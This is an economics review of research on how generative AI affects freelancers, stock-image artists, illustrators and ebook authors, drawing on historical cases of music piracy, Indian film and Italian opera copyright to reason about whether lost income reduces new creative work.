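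Siddiq and Zhang think the reason is that AI makes freelancers' work more alike. If a cheap translator with AI is nearly as good as an expensive one, clients have less reason to pay for experience. That would be a case of AI making selling cheaper, because the client still hires someone. But self-production could have a similar effect, because a client who can translate a document herself won't pay as much for a translator and may consider only the cheapest ones.

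Unlike the loyal buyers of branded drugs, the clients who remain in exposed freelance fields seem to care more about price than before, which makes it harder for freelancers to raise their rates.

The researchers saw each profile only as it was in March 2026. A freelancer who won more work by cutting her rate in 2024 would seem to have always charged the lower rate, although the researchers found that rates were fairly stable. They couldn't see freelancers who had closed their accounts, so they may have missed some of the worst losses. The contribution of price had also started to change before ChatGPT, by about a seventh as much as it changed afterwards.

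### Comparing ChatGPT conversations with job posts

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) is the study that bears most directly on self-production. It covers both how people use AI and what they hire freelancers to do. Chin, Kala and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, used an AI model to sort 36,896 personal and work-related ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into the categories that Upwork uses for job posts.

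Content writing, such as blog posts and articles, made up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3 percent of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. Video and animation made up 1 percent of the conversations and 10 percent of the posts. The gap in writing doesn't measure lost sales, because the conversations came from consumer accounts, and many people who ask ChatGPT for a story or a difficult email would never have hired a writer.

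To test whether demand fell most where people used ChatGPT most, the researchers calculated a ratio for each of 63 categories:

AI intensity = share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 ÷ share of Upwork posts in early 2023

They compared this with the change in each category's share of Upwork posts between those two periods. In 43 categories, the results fit the idea that people were using ChatGPT instead of hiring. Either the ratio was above 1 and the category lost share, or the ratio was below 1 and the category gained share. If the two were unrelated, roughly half the categories would fit. Content writing is the clearest case, since its posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall.

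The other 20 categories don't fit. Six gained share even though people used ChatGPT heavily for that kind of work, and 14 lost share even though people used it relatively little.

A category can also gain share while losing jobs. If the total number of posts falls from 1,000 to 700 and video posts fall from 100 to 90, video's share rises from 10 percent to almost 13 percent. A ranking by share would put video editors among the winners even though they have less work.

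Web development shows another weakness of the comparison. Its share of Upwork posts fell by about 2 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, the largest drop of any category, but web development accounted for less than 0.5 percent of ChatGPT conversations. People who build their own websites may use a coding agent or a website builder instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, in which case the study's data would not include them. Mobile development gained 2.3 points over the same period, so some clients may have wanted an app instead of a website.

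Chin and colleagues didn't match individual ChatGPT users to individual Upwork clients, so they can't show that anyone who started writing her own blog posts stopped hiring a writer. They call their evidence descriptive. Following the same clients' posts before and after they started using ChatGPT would be much more informative. OpenAI and Upwork each have half of the data for such a study. Both also have a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers.

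The study also looks at posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Fixed-price posts of this kind had budgets about 52 percent higher than other fixed-price posts in the same category and month. For hourly work, posted rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. These clients seem to be buying larger projects rather than paying much more per hour.

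The AI-related posts more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together, such as AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Clients may be doing the simple parts themselves and hiring someone for the rest, or AI may have made new kinds of project worth doing. Chin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yiu and others, which found that the freelancers most exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid on more valuable contracts, although their specialised skills could make this difficult.

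### Fewer clients who each spend more

For the third quarter of 2025, Upwork (2025) reported 794,000 active clients, who had spent an average of $5,036 each over a year. For the second quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 active clients and an average of $5,230. Fiverr's client numbers have also fallen while average spending per client has risen.

As with the designer who lost her nine smallest customers, the average can rise without any change in prices. Clients' total yearly spending hardly changed:

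794,000 × $5,036 = $4.00 billion

763,000 × $5,230 = $3.99 billion

If 31,000 clients who each spent about $260 a year had left, that alone would have raised the average from $5,036 to $5,230. In reality, some clients joined while others left, and those who stayed may have changed their spending. Still, the small difference in hourly rates that Chin and colleagues found suggests that higher spending comes more from larger projects than from higher prices.

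Upwork says that simpler work is moving to automation. Small clients may be leaving because they can now do that work themselves, but its accounts don't show where they went.

Total spending has recently started to fall. It was $966.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, 4 percent less than a year earlier. For the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported $914 million, about 10 percent less than the $1.02 billion that Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives for the same quarter of 2025. Upwork describes a "rotation" towards larger clients and more complex work, but growth in that work hasn't yet made up for the decline in other work.

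### Why the early estimates may be too low for 2026

The data in the four earliest studies end between April and September 2023. AI models could draft an article then, but they could rarely finish a whole freelance project. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

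This doesn't mean that freelancers will lose 41.3 percent of their work. A client doesn't know in advance which projects the agent will get right, and she has to check the result. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project. An agent's attempt costs $20, and the client spends two hours on instructions and checking, which she values at $50 an hour. If she tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, her expected cost is

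$120 + (1 − success rate) × $500.

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first would cost the client $607.50 on average, so she hires the freelancer straight away. At 21 percent it would cost $515, and she would still go straight to the freelancer. At 41.3 percent it would cost $413.50, so she tries the agent first, and the freelancer loses about 41 of every 100 such projects. She starts trying the agent first when its success rate passes 24 percent. If instructions and checking took her four hours instead of two, that threshold would be 44 percent.

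Real clients have different costs, so they wouldn't all switch at once. But, as with streaming subscriptions, AI could improve a lot with little effect on freelancers and then take many of their jobs after a further improvement. Extending the trend from 2023 could therefore greatly underestimate the effect. The most recent figures here don't settle the matter either, because they cover Upwork's third quarter, which ended more than a month before Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2.

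## Checking whether lower income means less new work

A freelancer who loses a commission hasn't done the work yet. Someone who draws an illustration first and looks for buyers afterwards has to decide in advance whether it will earn enough. Suppose she expects an income of R, and the work costs F to create, including what she could have earned by doing something else. If money is her only reason to make it, she goes ahead when

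R ≥ F.

The *entry condition* implies that some projects stop being worthwhile if new work costs money to bring out and revenue falls while everything else stays the same. Waldfogel explains this in Digitopoly's *Piracy Undermining Content Creation* (2014).

Suppose the illustration in the running example costs $25,000 to create. If nobody can generate a substitute, the seller expects $100,000 in income, so she makes the illustration. If buyers' full costs of generating range from $0 to $80, she expects $31,250 and makes it for an expected profit of $6,250. If those full costs halve, she expects $22,500 and doesn't make it, because she would expect to lose $2,500.

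If full costs range from $0 to K, and K is at least $20, the most she can earn is

1,000 × (20 + K)² ÷ 4K.

This equals $25,000 when K is about $52. Until K falls that far, she can lose up to three-quarters of her income to AI and still make the illustration.

The condition applies only to work that doesn't exist yet. If she had already finished the illustration when full costs halved, she would go on selling it at $30, because $22,500 is better than nothing. A market can therefore keep selling old work for years after new work has stopped being profitable. An analyst trying to detect crowding out has to count new works instead of sales.

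Projects also differ in cost. Suppose ten illustrators each plan a project for their own 1,000 buyers, and the projects cost $5,000, $10,000 and so on up to $50,000. At an income of $100,000 each, all ten go ahead. At $31,250 six do, and at $22,500 only four. Economists measure this response with the supply elasticity, the percentage change in new works divided by the percentage change in income. Here it is about 0.6 for the first fall in income and 1.2 for the second, because more of the remaining projects were close to breaking even.

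### Recorded music after Napster

*Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) reports that worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by 70 percent after 1999. Yet the number of new music products released each year tripled between 2000 and 2008. Waldfogel wrote in his 2014 post that economists could not see harm from piracy in the evidence about content creation.

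The additional releases might have been bad. To test this, Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, built indices of the quality of each year's music. One used critics' retrospective lists of the best recordings. The others used sales and airplay, assuming that people keep buying and playing better music for longer. For example, if songs from 1994 made up 2 percent of radio play in 1999, and songs from 2004 made up 3 percent in 2009, the 2004 songs seem to have been better, since both groups were five years old.

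The amount of high-quality music didn't fall after Napster, according to the critics' lists. Waldfogel reports in a later chapter, *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, that quality went up by the other measures. Income may still matter, because the indices only compare music from before and after Napster. They can't show whether musicians would have recorded even more good music if their revenue had held up.

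Some musicians also made money from concerts. In *Supply responses to digital distribution*, Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012) found evidence that file sharing reduced album sales but increased demand for live performances, especially by lesser-known artists, possibly because more people had heard their music.

R in the entry condition should therefore include everything a work brings in. Suppose an album costs $10,000 to make, and piracy reduces its income from sales from $12,000 to $7,000. If the pirated copies also bring the band another $4,000 in profit from concerts, the album earns $11,000 in total and is still worth making.

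### Indian film after the video recorder

*Piracy and New Product Creation* (Telang and Waldfogel, 2014) found a case in which new work did decline. By the late 1980s India had about 60,000 video parlours and 30,000 cassette libraries, almost all of which dealt in pirated films. In the 1990s more than 30,000 cable operators competed for customers, and almost all of them showed two or three films a day, mostly without a licence and often while the same films were playing in nearby cinemas.

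Nobody recorded how many people watched pirated films, so the researchers looked for signs of piracy in cinema revenue. They had figures for the top 20 Hindi films of each year from 1960 to 2010, and for the top 50 from 1981. To avoid mistaking a run of bad films for piracy, they adjusted for each film's user rating on IMDb. By their estimates, revenue per film between 1985 and 2000 was about 31 to 40 percent below its long-run trend. They reported the shortfall as 38 to 50 percent, but those figures are differences in logarithms rather than ordinary percentages.

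The number of new films grew from 1960 to 1985, fell sharply until the late 1990s, and recovered after 2000. Telang and Waldfogel used four counts because each had problems. The censor board's total, for example, counts dubbed versions as separate films. All four counts show the same pattern. Their estimates of the supply elasticity range from 0.14 to 0.79 and average 0.54. At an elasticity of 0.6, a 40 percent fall in revenue would reduce the number of new films by about a quarter.

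The average rating of the top films fell after the early 1980s and rose again after 2000, which suggests that producers didn't respond by making fewer but better films.

India's population and economy grew throughout the slump, and the number of films made in the United States, Britain and France rose, so a general decline in film-making doesn't explain the slump. Legal television may have taken some of the audience, since 23 million Indian households had a set by 1989. That would be a serious problem for an estimate of piracy's effect, but it matters less for the entry condition, because producers who lose their audience to television have the same reason to make fewer films as those who lose it to piracy. Still, the elasticity comes from one long slump in one industry, and anything else that made films less worth producing in those years would distort it.

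### Copyright and Italian opera

*Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) examines what happens when creators can earn more. Parts of Italy adopted copyright at different times, depending on when Napoleon's armies won control of them. Lombardy and Venetia had it from 1801, before other states. Copyright let composers collect money when other theatres staged their operas, in addition to the fee for the first production.

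The study used difference-in-differences and found that copyright led to significantly more new operas. The operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and by how long they stayed popular. We would expect this if composers care about money, because a composer who is paid only once has little financial reason to write something that theatres will revive in 20 years.

The timing of military victories makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of states that chose their own laws, since a state with a thriving opera scene might have adopted copyright because composers demanded it. But some of the increase could have come from composers who moved their premieres to a state with copyright. Those moves would raise the number of operas in one state and lower it in another, so the difference between them would overstate the gain for Italy as a whole.

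### Why music and film responded differently

Danaher and colleagues argue that lost sales weaken the incentive to create new work if nothing else changes. In recorded music, however, digital technology also made recording, promotion and distribution much cheaper, and the savings were large enough that the number of releases grew while revenue collapsed. In India, video recorders and cable gave audiences free films but didn't make films cheaper to produce.

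Telang and Waldfogel also compare India with Hollywood, where revenue rose. The major studios' revenue, adjusted for inflation, grew from $9.2 billion in 1980 to $42.9 billion in 2007. They released only about 17 percent more films a year in the early 2000s than in the early 1980s, which implies a supply elasticity of about 0.05.

| Case | Income from the work | Cost of making it | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
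| Recorded music after 1999 | Fell by 70 percent | Fell sharply | Number of releases tripled by 2008 |
| Indian film, 1985–2000 | Fell by about a third | No fall to make up for it | Fell |
| Hollywood after 1980 | More than quadrupled | Probably rose with stars' pay | Rose by about 17 percent |
| Italian opera with copyright | Probably rose | No known change | Rose |

The response in Hollywood was probably small partly because cinemas could show only so many films, and partly because actors and directors took much of the extra money. If so, a fall in revenue might lead studios to pay their stars less instead of making fewer films. Indian film-makers probably had less room for pay cuts, because their pay was closer to what they needed to stay in the business.

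F should therefore be the least that the people making a work would accept, which may be lower than what they get now. Suppose the illustration's $25,000 cost includes a $10,000 fee for a famous artist who would do it for $6,000 if nobody offered more. Its minimum cost is then $21,000, so it is still worth making when income falls to $22,500. An ordinary illustrator who earns barely enough to stay in the profession can't accept a lower fee.

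Film production has become much cheaper since 2005, and the number of new independent American films has grown roughly tenfold. Telang and Waldfogel therefore doubt that a fall in revenue like India's would necessarily reduce the number of American films today.

### Why more attempts produce more hits

Cheaper production would bring little benefit if it added only works that almost nobody wanted. Suppose falling costs let record labels release 30 songs a year instead of ten. If the labels knew which songs people would like, they would already have been releasing the best ten, and the 20 extra songs would all be less popular. But if every song has a one in ten chance of being a hit and nobody can tell which will be, tripling the number of songs raises the expected number of hits from one to three.

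Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that music is closer to the second case. They cite estimates that only about 10 percent of new films succeed commercially, with similar figures for books and music. In their model, an investor estimates a song's future revenue with some random error and releases the song if the estimate exceeds the cost. When the cost falls, investors also release songs they expect to earn modest revenue, and some of those become very popular.

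To measure the benefit of the additional releases, Aguiar and Waldfogel used sales of digital tracks in 17 countries in 2011 to estimate what listeners would have lost without two-thirds of the recent releases. If labels could predict success perfectly, the missing songs would be the least popular ones. With a more realistic level of prediction, many popular songs would be missing as well, and the additional releases are worth nearly 20 times as much to listeners as they are under perfect prediction. This ratio depends heavily on how well labels can predict success, which nobody knows precisely, and Aguiar and Waldfogel describe their model as an illustration.

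Listeners also have to find the good songs. They seem to have managed it after Napster, when independent labels and new artists made up a growing share of best-sellers. Waldfogel suggests that internet radio and online reviews helped. Finding good songs may be harder now that AI tracks make up about half of the uploads to a service like Deezer.

If falling income leads labels to release a third fewer songs, and they can't predict which songs will be hits, about a third of the hits will be lost too. AI could therefore discourage good work as well as mediocre work.

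### Creators who would work for less

Many people write songs or draw because they enjoy it or want others to see their work. If making a work is worth M to its creator apart from the money, she goes ahead when

R + M ≥ F.

An illustrator who would enjoy the $25,000 project enough to give up $3,000 for it will still make it when she expects to earn $22,500. Enjoying the work may have helped music survive the loss of revenue, since a songwriter can now record at home in the evenings. It helps a film producer less, because a producer has to pay a crew.

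Creators who work for love still have to pay rent. If a musician takes a full-time job and records an album every three years instead of every year, the number of musicians stays the same, but she makes two-thirds fewer albums. Counting active creators would therefore miss some crowding out. M can also fall if she wanted an audience and people listen to generated music instead.

The opera study suggests that money can matter even in an art with strong traditions and plenty of prestige. Money probably matters least for work that one person can finish cheaply in their spare time.

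### Applying the entry condition to AI

AI can reduce a creator's income, as file sharing did, and also reduce the cost of making new work, as digital recording did, so the analyst has to compare the two reductions. A project that only just broke even before AI is still worth making only if its cost falls by at least the same percentage as its income. In the running example, income falls from $100,000 to $22,500, so a project that used to cost $100,000 needs a cost reduction of at least 77.5 percent. The illustration, which cost $25,000 to make and was very profitable, needs a reduction of only 10 percent.

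Researchers need to measure the cost of producing original work. AI may let an illustrator produce variations on a finished drawing almost for free, but she may still spend weeks developing the idea and style for the original. A documentary maker can edit faster with AI but still has to spend months getting people to talk to her. The freelance studies don't measure this cost. Some estimate how many tasks a language model can speed up, but those tasks are only part of producing an original work.

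If costs do fall a long way, rivals are likely to appear. Suppose AI reduces the cost of the illustration to $10,000, and a second illustrator offers one that buyers like equally well. If they split the $22,500, each earns $11,250, which is enough to cover the cost. The amount of new work has doubled and each creator's income has halved, which is market dilution without crowding out. Competition may also push the price down until only one of them can stay in business.

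The other thing to check is whether creators can sell something that buyers can't generate. When generating costs buyers nothing, a seller can charge at most B − S, the extra value of the bought version. With Q buyers, money alone will pay for new work only if

(B − S) × Q ≥ F.

The illustration fails this test at its original cost of $25,000, because $20 × 1,000 is only $20,000. It would pass with 1,250 buyers, or if the bought version were worth $25 more than the generated one. Work for a small audience needs a much larger advantage per buyer, so a $25,000 training film with 50 buyers has to be worth $500 more to each of them than anything they could generate.

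AI can both lower F and shrink the difference between B and S. If the illustrator cuts her costs by using the same image model as her customers, they may decide that her work is no better than theirs.

Concerts are harder to replace, because nobody can generate a live performance by a particular singer. But musicians may not be able to make up lost income through concerts as they did during the file-sharing years. Someone who pirated a band's album heard the band and might buy a ticket. When a café plays generated piano music, its customers don't discover a pianist. If such music replaces recordings by unknown pianists, fewer people will discover them, and they could lose concert income as well.

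It may take years to see whether new work is declining. Indian film production fell for more than a decade after its peak in 1985, and the first popular image generators came out only in 2022. If the number of new works has held up so far, costs may have fallen enough to make up for lost income, or creators may not have given up yet.

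## Measuring what AI does to human-made images, art and books

Several research teams have counted new pictures and books on large websites since 2022, so it is possible to look for crowding out directly. Mostly sellers use AI on these sites, so the counts can show whether customers accept AI-made substitutes and whether human sellers then leave, but not what would happen if every customer generated her own pictures.

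### A stock-image site that let AI into some of its markets

Stock-image sites license pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022, one of the largest announced it would accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept them out of markets for pictures containing brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) treats each keyword as a market and uses difference-in-differences to compare the markets open to AI with the brand-name ones.

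The site charges the same price for every picture and didn't change this when AI arrived. Unlike the illustrator in the running example, an artist who was losing customers couldn't cut her price, so the effects of AI appear in the number of pictures sold.

Goldberg presented newer results in May 2026. The table shows the estimated effects in the markets open to AI, taken from the abstract in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). "Human-made" means made without generative AI.

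| | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Suppose a market would have had 100 new images and 100 sales a month without AI. With AI, it has 236 new images, 85 of them human-made, and 182 sales, 72 of them of human-made images. Customers buy 110 AI images, and human artists lose 28 sales, or about one for every four AI images sold. Customers clearly accept AI images as substitutes, even when they are labeled. Most of the AI sales seem to be additional, but they may not bring in much more money. Customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so some may just be using more of their allowance.

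By the same arithmetic, the human artists who remain make about 20 percent more images each and sell about as many as before. They may be working harder to earn the same amount, or the artists who left may have been the ones who uploaded little. Goldberg and Lam also estimate the quality of images by predicting how well they would sell. The quality of human-made images rose by 2 percent, which suggests that weaker artists left. (Some of the missing artists may have switched to AI.)

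The 2025 version of the study has noticeably different figures. It estimates that the total number of artists rose by 88 percent, production by 78 percent and total sales by 39 percent, while the number of artists working without AI fell by 23 percent. Both versions find that the market grew and human artists lost ground, but the percentages could change again.

The comparison with brand-name markets could overstate how much human work disappeared. If human artists avoided competition from AI by making more pictures with brand names, the same pictures would count as a loss in one market and a gain in the other. The comparison is also a poor way to detect self-production. If a café cancels its subscription because it now generates its own pictures, sales can fall in both kinds of market, so the comparison would miss much of the loss.

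### Where human photographers and illustrators went

Goldberg and Lam used software that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. They found that AI images are heavily concentrated, with many resembling one another. A hundredth sunset adds little for a customer who already has 99 to choose from, which may limit the value of the extra images. Human artists responded by moving into niches, where their images look less like everyone else's.

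An unusual subject may not be enough to protect them. According to the 2025 version, AI production grew proportionally more in small markets, and some niche markets switched almost completely to AI. A small market is a keyword with few images, such as a rare breed of goat. A goat photographer could still face many AI-generated images of goats, and would probably do better with pictures that don't resemble those images.

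Human-made production fell much less in markets where most images show people, and fewer human artists left those markets. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in an image, which can be difficult to get for an AI-generated likeness.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Viewing illustrations is free, and artists can earn money by selling subscriptions, commissions or books to viewers. In October 2022 the company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with only 4 percent of new comics. The generator gave different results each time, so a character's hair or clothes might change between panels.

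Because of this difference, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses comic artists as a comparison group. The data cover every post on the site and include about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who joined before the launch. Fewer than 0.5 percent of these artists switched to posting mainly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted nearly 90 percent of the AI content. The AI users among them averaged about 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for existing illustrators.

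Over the first six months, existing illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to those of comic artists. The most prolific 1 percent uploaded about 15 percent less, while the least prolific half uploaded about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. A study of only successful artists could therefore overstate the average loss.

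Viewers also paid less attention to each illustration. Bookmarks, which people use to save posts they like, fell by 28 to 32 percent per illustration relative to comics. Fewer bookmarks can mean fewer future subscribers, and less satisfaction for someone who draws mainly to be seen, so both R and M fall in the entry condition. AI illustrations received an average of 63 bookmarks a month among existing members' recent posts, compared with 75 for human-made illustrations.

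To test whether competition was responsible, the researchers compared franchises such as Pokémon and the video game *Genshin Impact*. In franchises where newcomers posted more AI images relative to the number of earlier illustrations, human illustrators lost more bookmarks. They also tended to reduce their uploads more, but that relationship is weak and could be due to chance.

Some illustrators tried to avoid competing with AI images. The 15 percent whose usual descriptive tags were most popular with AI users had used the most crowded tags about 20 percent of the time, and cut this by about 2 percentage points. Those whose favourite franchises attracted the most AI images began to draw characters from more franchises. An illustrator who had drawn only Pokémon might add *Naruto*, perhaps hoping that AI users wouldn't flood both.

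The estimated fall in uploads, relative to comic artists, was 14.3 percent for illustrators who linked to commercial sites and 9.4 percent for other illustrators. The difference arises because commercial comic artists, who are in the comparison group, increased their uploads relative to other comic artists. The study's coefficients imply that commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6 percent better than those of other illustrators, so the larger estimate is not evidence that people who draw for money cut back more.

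The 10.1 percent may be too low as a measure of crowding out. The study removes artists from the data after their last post, so an illustrator who stopped posting in October 2022 isn't counted as posting nothing in November. Many comic artists also draw illustrations, so AI may have affected the comparison group too. The data end in March 2023, when image generators were much worse than they are now.

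### Artists who posted less without making less

An artist can stop posting on a website but keep working. DeviantArt, another large art site, launched an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022 and included its members' art in the training data by default. Many members protested, and some closed their accounts. The site reversed the default two days later, but artists still worried about how AI companies would use their work.

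In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) followed artists whose work DeviantArt had chosen for its daily featured section. Lin excluded those who used AI and compared digital artists with people who made things like jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works than they otherwise would have.

However, Lin also had Instagram records for 1,467 of the artists in the two groups, and the digital artists posted no less there. They seem to have kept making art but withheld some of it from DeviantArt. The withheld works were no better or worse than usual, judging by how people responded on Instagram. Lin found no evidence that AI art drew attention away from these artists, so they may have been protesting or trying to stop AI from imitating their work.

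A study of another art site, LOFTER, supports the same conclusion. Lin reports that Huang, Fu and Ghose found a 40 to 50 percent fall in published works after LOFTER added an image generator, and that the fall persisted after the site removed it. This suggests that artists were not only avoiding competition from the generator.

The 21 percent therefore measures how much less art people posted on DeviantArt, and is a poor guide to how much less they made. Kim and colleagues didn't check what illustrators posted elsewhere, so withholding could also explain some of the fall on Pixiv. But bookmarks fell most in the franchises with the most AI images, which suggests that competition was at least part of the reason illustrators posted less there.

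About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's study used AI, and those of them who had been on the site before DreamUp published 55 to 60 percent more works afterwards. They published more because AI made it easier to produce work to sell, and artists who avoided AI now have to compete with the additional works.

### Three times as many new ebooks

Books have followed a different course so far. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that the number of new books released on Amazon each month tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. The monthly total rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). In the May 2026 version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, releases in the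 busiest month of 2025 were about nine times higher than in the busiest month of 2022 for travel and five times higher for self-help, but only 1.3 times higher for literature and fiction.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured how much people used each book by the number of ratings it received, which closely follows sales. They ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. The books with AI text got about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month.

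Most of this gap comes from the kind of author who uses AI. New authors used it far more than established ones, and among established authors, those whose earlier books had done well used it least. But when the same author published books with and without AI in 2023, the AI books got about 35 percent fewer ratings. That difference has since shrunk, probably because the models improved.

Average usage of new books fell, but readers ended up with more books they liked. Suppose 1,000 books come out each month and one in ten finds a modest readership. If releases rise to 3,000 and only one in 20 succeeds, the average book does worse, but there are 150 modest successes instead of 100. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 200 most-used new books in each category and month were used no more than their counterparts had been before, but books ranked below the top 200 were used more than earlier books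 at the same ranks.

### How much readers gained

The May version estimates the gain in consumer surplus with a standard model of how people choose among many products. Each book j has an average appeal δⱼ, which takes account of its price, and the surplus from a set of books is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δⱼ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)].

The sum covers every book in the set. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how readily readers swap one book for another. The study mainly assumes σ is 0.443, in which case doubling the number of equally appealing books raises the term after the 1 by 47 percent. If σ is 0.75, the term rises by only 19 percent, because each added book is a closer substitute for the existing ones.

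The researchers calculated the surplus from each year's new books with and without the AI ones. The AI books raised that surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 gain falls from 9.8 to 3.2 percent as σ rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The gains would be smaller as a share of the surplus from all books, including older ones.

This estimate has fallen since January 2026, when Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. That version compared all books from before and after language models spread, without checking which ones contained AI text. NBER's May summary gives 5 to 10 percent, and the latest revision says only that AI books raised surplus modestly. None of the models subtracts the time it takes to find a good book among three times as many new ones.

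### Did authors stop writing?

There is little sign that AI books have displaced those written without AI. If 60 percent of 300,000 monthly releases contain AI text, the other 120,000 still match or exceed the monthly total before ChatGPT. New authors could have replaced experienced ones without changing that number, so Reimers and Waldfogel also collected data on all 479,650 books released in eight narrow categories since 2008. Authors who had published before language models spread released more books from 2024 onwards, and the paper's latest revision finds that they released about as many without AI as before.

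The finding that authors' output held steady comes from comparing it with their own past output, allowing for how long they had been publishing. The image studies instead compare artists with a group that AI affected less. If authors' output would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, a steady level would be a loss that the comparison with their past misses.

The result also depends on the detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. Established authors' output without AI appears steady, but it could include a growing amount of AI work if they increasingly generate drafts and rewrite them until the text passes as human. A 1,000-word preview can also miss AI text later in the book.

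### What human authors earn from each book

Authors can keep publishing while earning less from each book. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues examined this using daily Amazon sales of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if it flagged more than a quarter of the passages.

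Those books made up 20 percent of the sample but earned only 11.3 percent of revenue up to 90 days after release. The 63 percent of books with no detected AI text earned 72.5 percent. But AI books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 sales, before Amazon's cut.

Readers may not have known they were buying AI-written novels. None of the books in the study disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated content to it but doesn't tell customers. The sales therefore show that readers will buy AI-written novels, but not that they would do so knowingly. The stock-image study is better evidence that people will knowingly buy AI-generated work.

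Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only ninefold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half. Some of this decline would have happened without AI, because older books usually sell less. The sample includes only books released since January 2023, so all of them were new at the start, but many had been out for years by 2026.

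Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem. Among books with no AI text, those released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The drop therefore can't be the result of poorly selling AI books pulling down the average. It is consistent with market dilution, a theory courts are now considering in copyright cases.

The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 percent. AI reached this genre later and less than the others, so Chakrabarty and colleagues take the rise as further evidence of dilution. That is reasonable, but there are only eight genres, and fantasy could have become more popular for other reasons. Average revenue also rose in 2024 before falling in 2025, even though AI books were spreading in both years.

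AI books did relatively better in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. In those genres, the lead of books without AI text in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author, and new titles compete for the same pool of borrowing, much as AI tracks do on a streaming service.

Some authors used AI to publish at a pace that would be hard to match without it. Of the 385 authors who released another AI book after their first, 287 increased their monthly output, and a few reached dozens of books a year. So far, self-published fiction seems to show dilution but no clear crowding out.

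### Why images and books differ

| Market | Human-made output | Sales or attention |
|---|---|---|
| Stock images | Fell by 15 percent | Sales of human-made images fell by 28 percent |
| Illustrations on Pixiv | Uploads fell by about 10 percent | Bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 percent |
| Digital art on DeviantArt | Posts fell by 21 percent, but not on Instagram | No sign that AI art diverted attention |
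| Ebooks on Amazon | Held steady among established authors | Revenue per human-written book fell in most fiction genres studied |

A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car rarely cares who took it. An AI image can replace the photograph as soon as it looks right, and the site selling the photograph sets a fixed price, so the photographer can't compete by charging less. Book readers are more likely to look for a particular author, which may protect established writers while newcomers struggle to be noticed.

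This protection is probably weaker for genre fiction, whose readers often want more of something familiar. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of phrases found in only a handful of earlier books. The share was 37 percent for bestselling self-published novels with no AI text, much closer to the 42 percent for AI bestsellers than to the 19 percent for novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards.

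Comic artists were safer than illustrators because the generators of 2022 couldn't keep a character consistent. Novelists had similar protection while language models struggled to sustain a long text. These protections last only until the models improve, and the ratings gap between AI and human books was already narrowing by 2025. A site's rule that a photographer's subjects must sign a release protects the photographer however well a model can draw, as long as the site keeps the rule.

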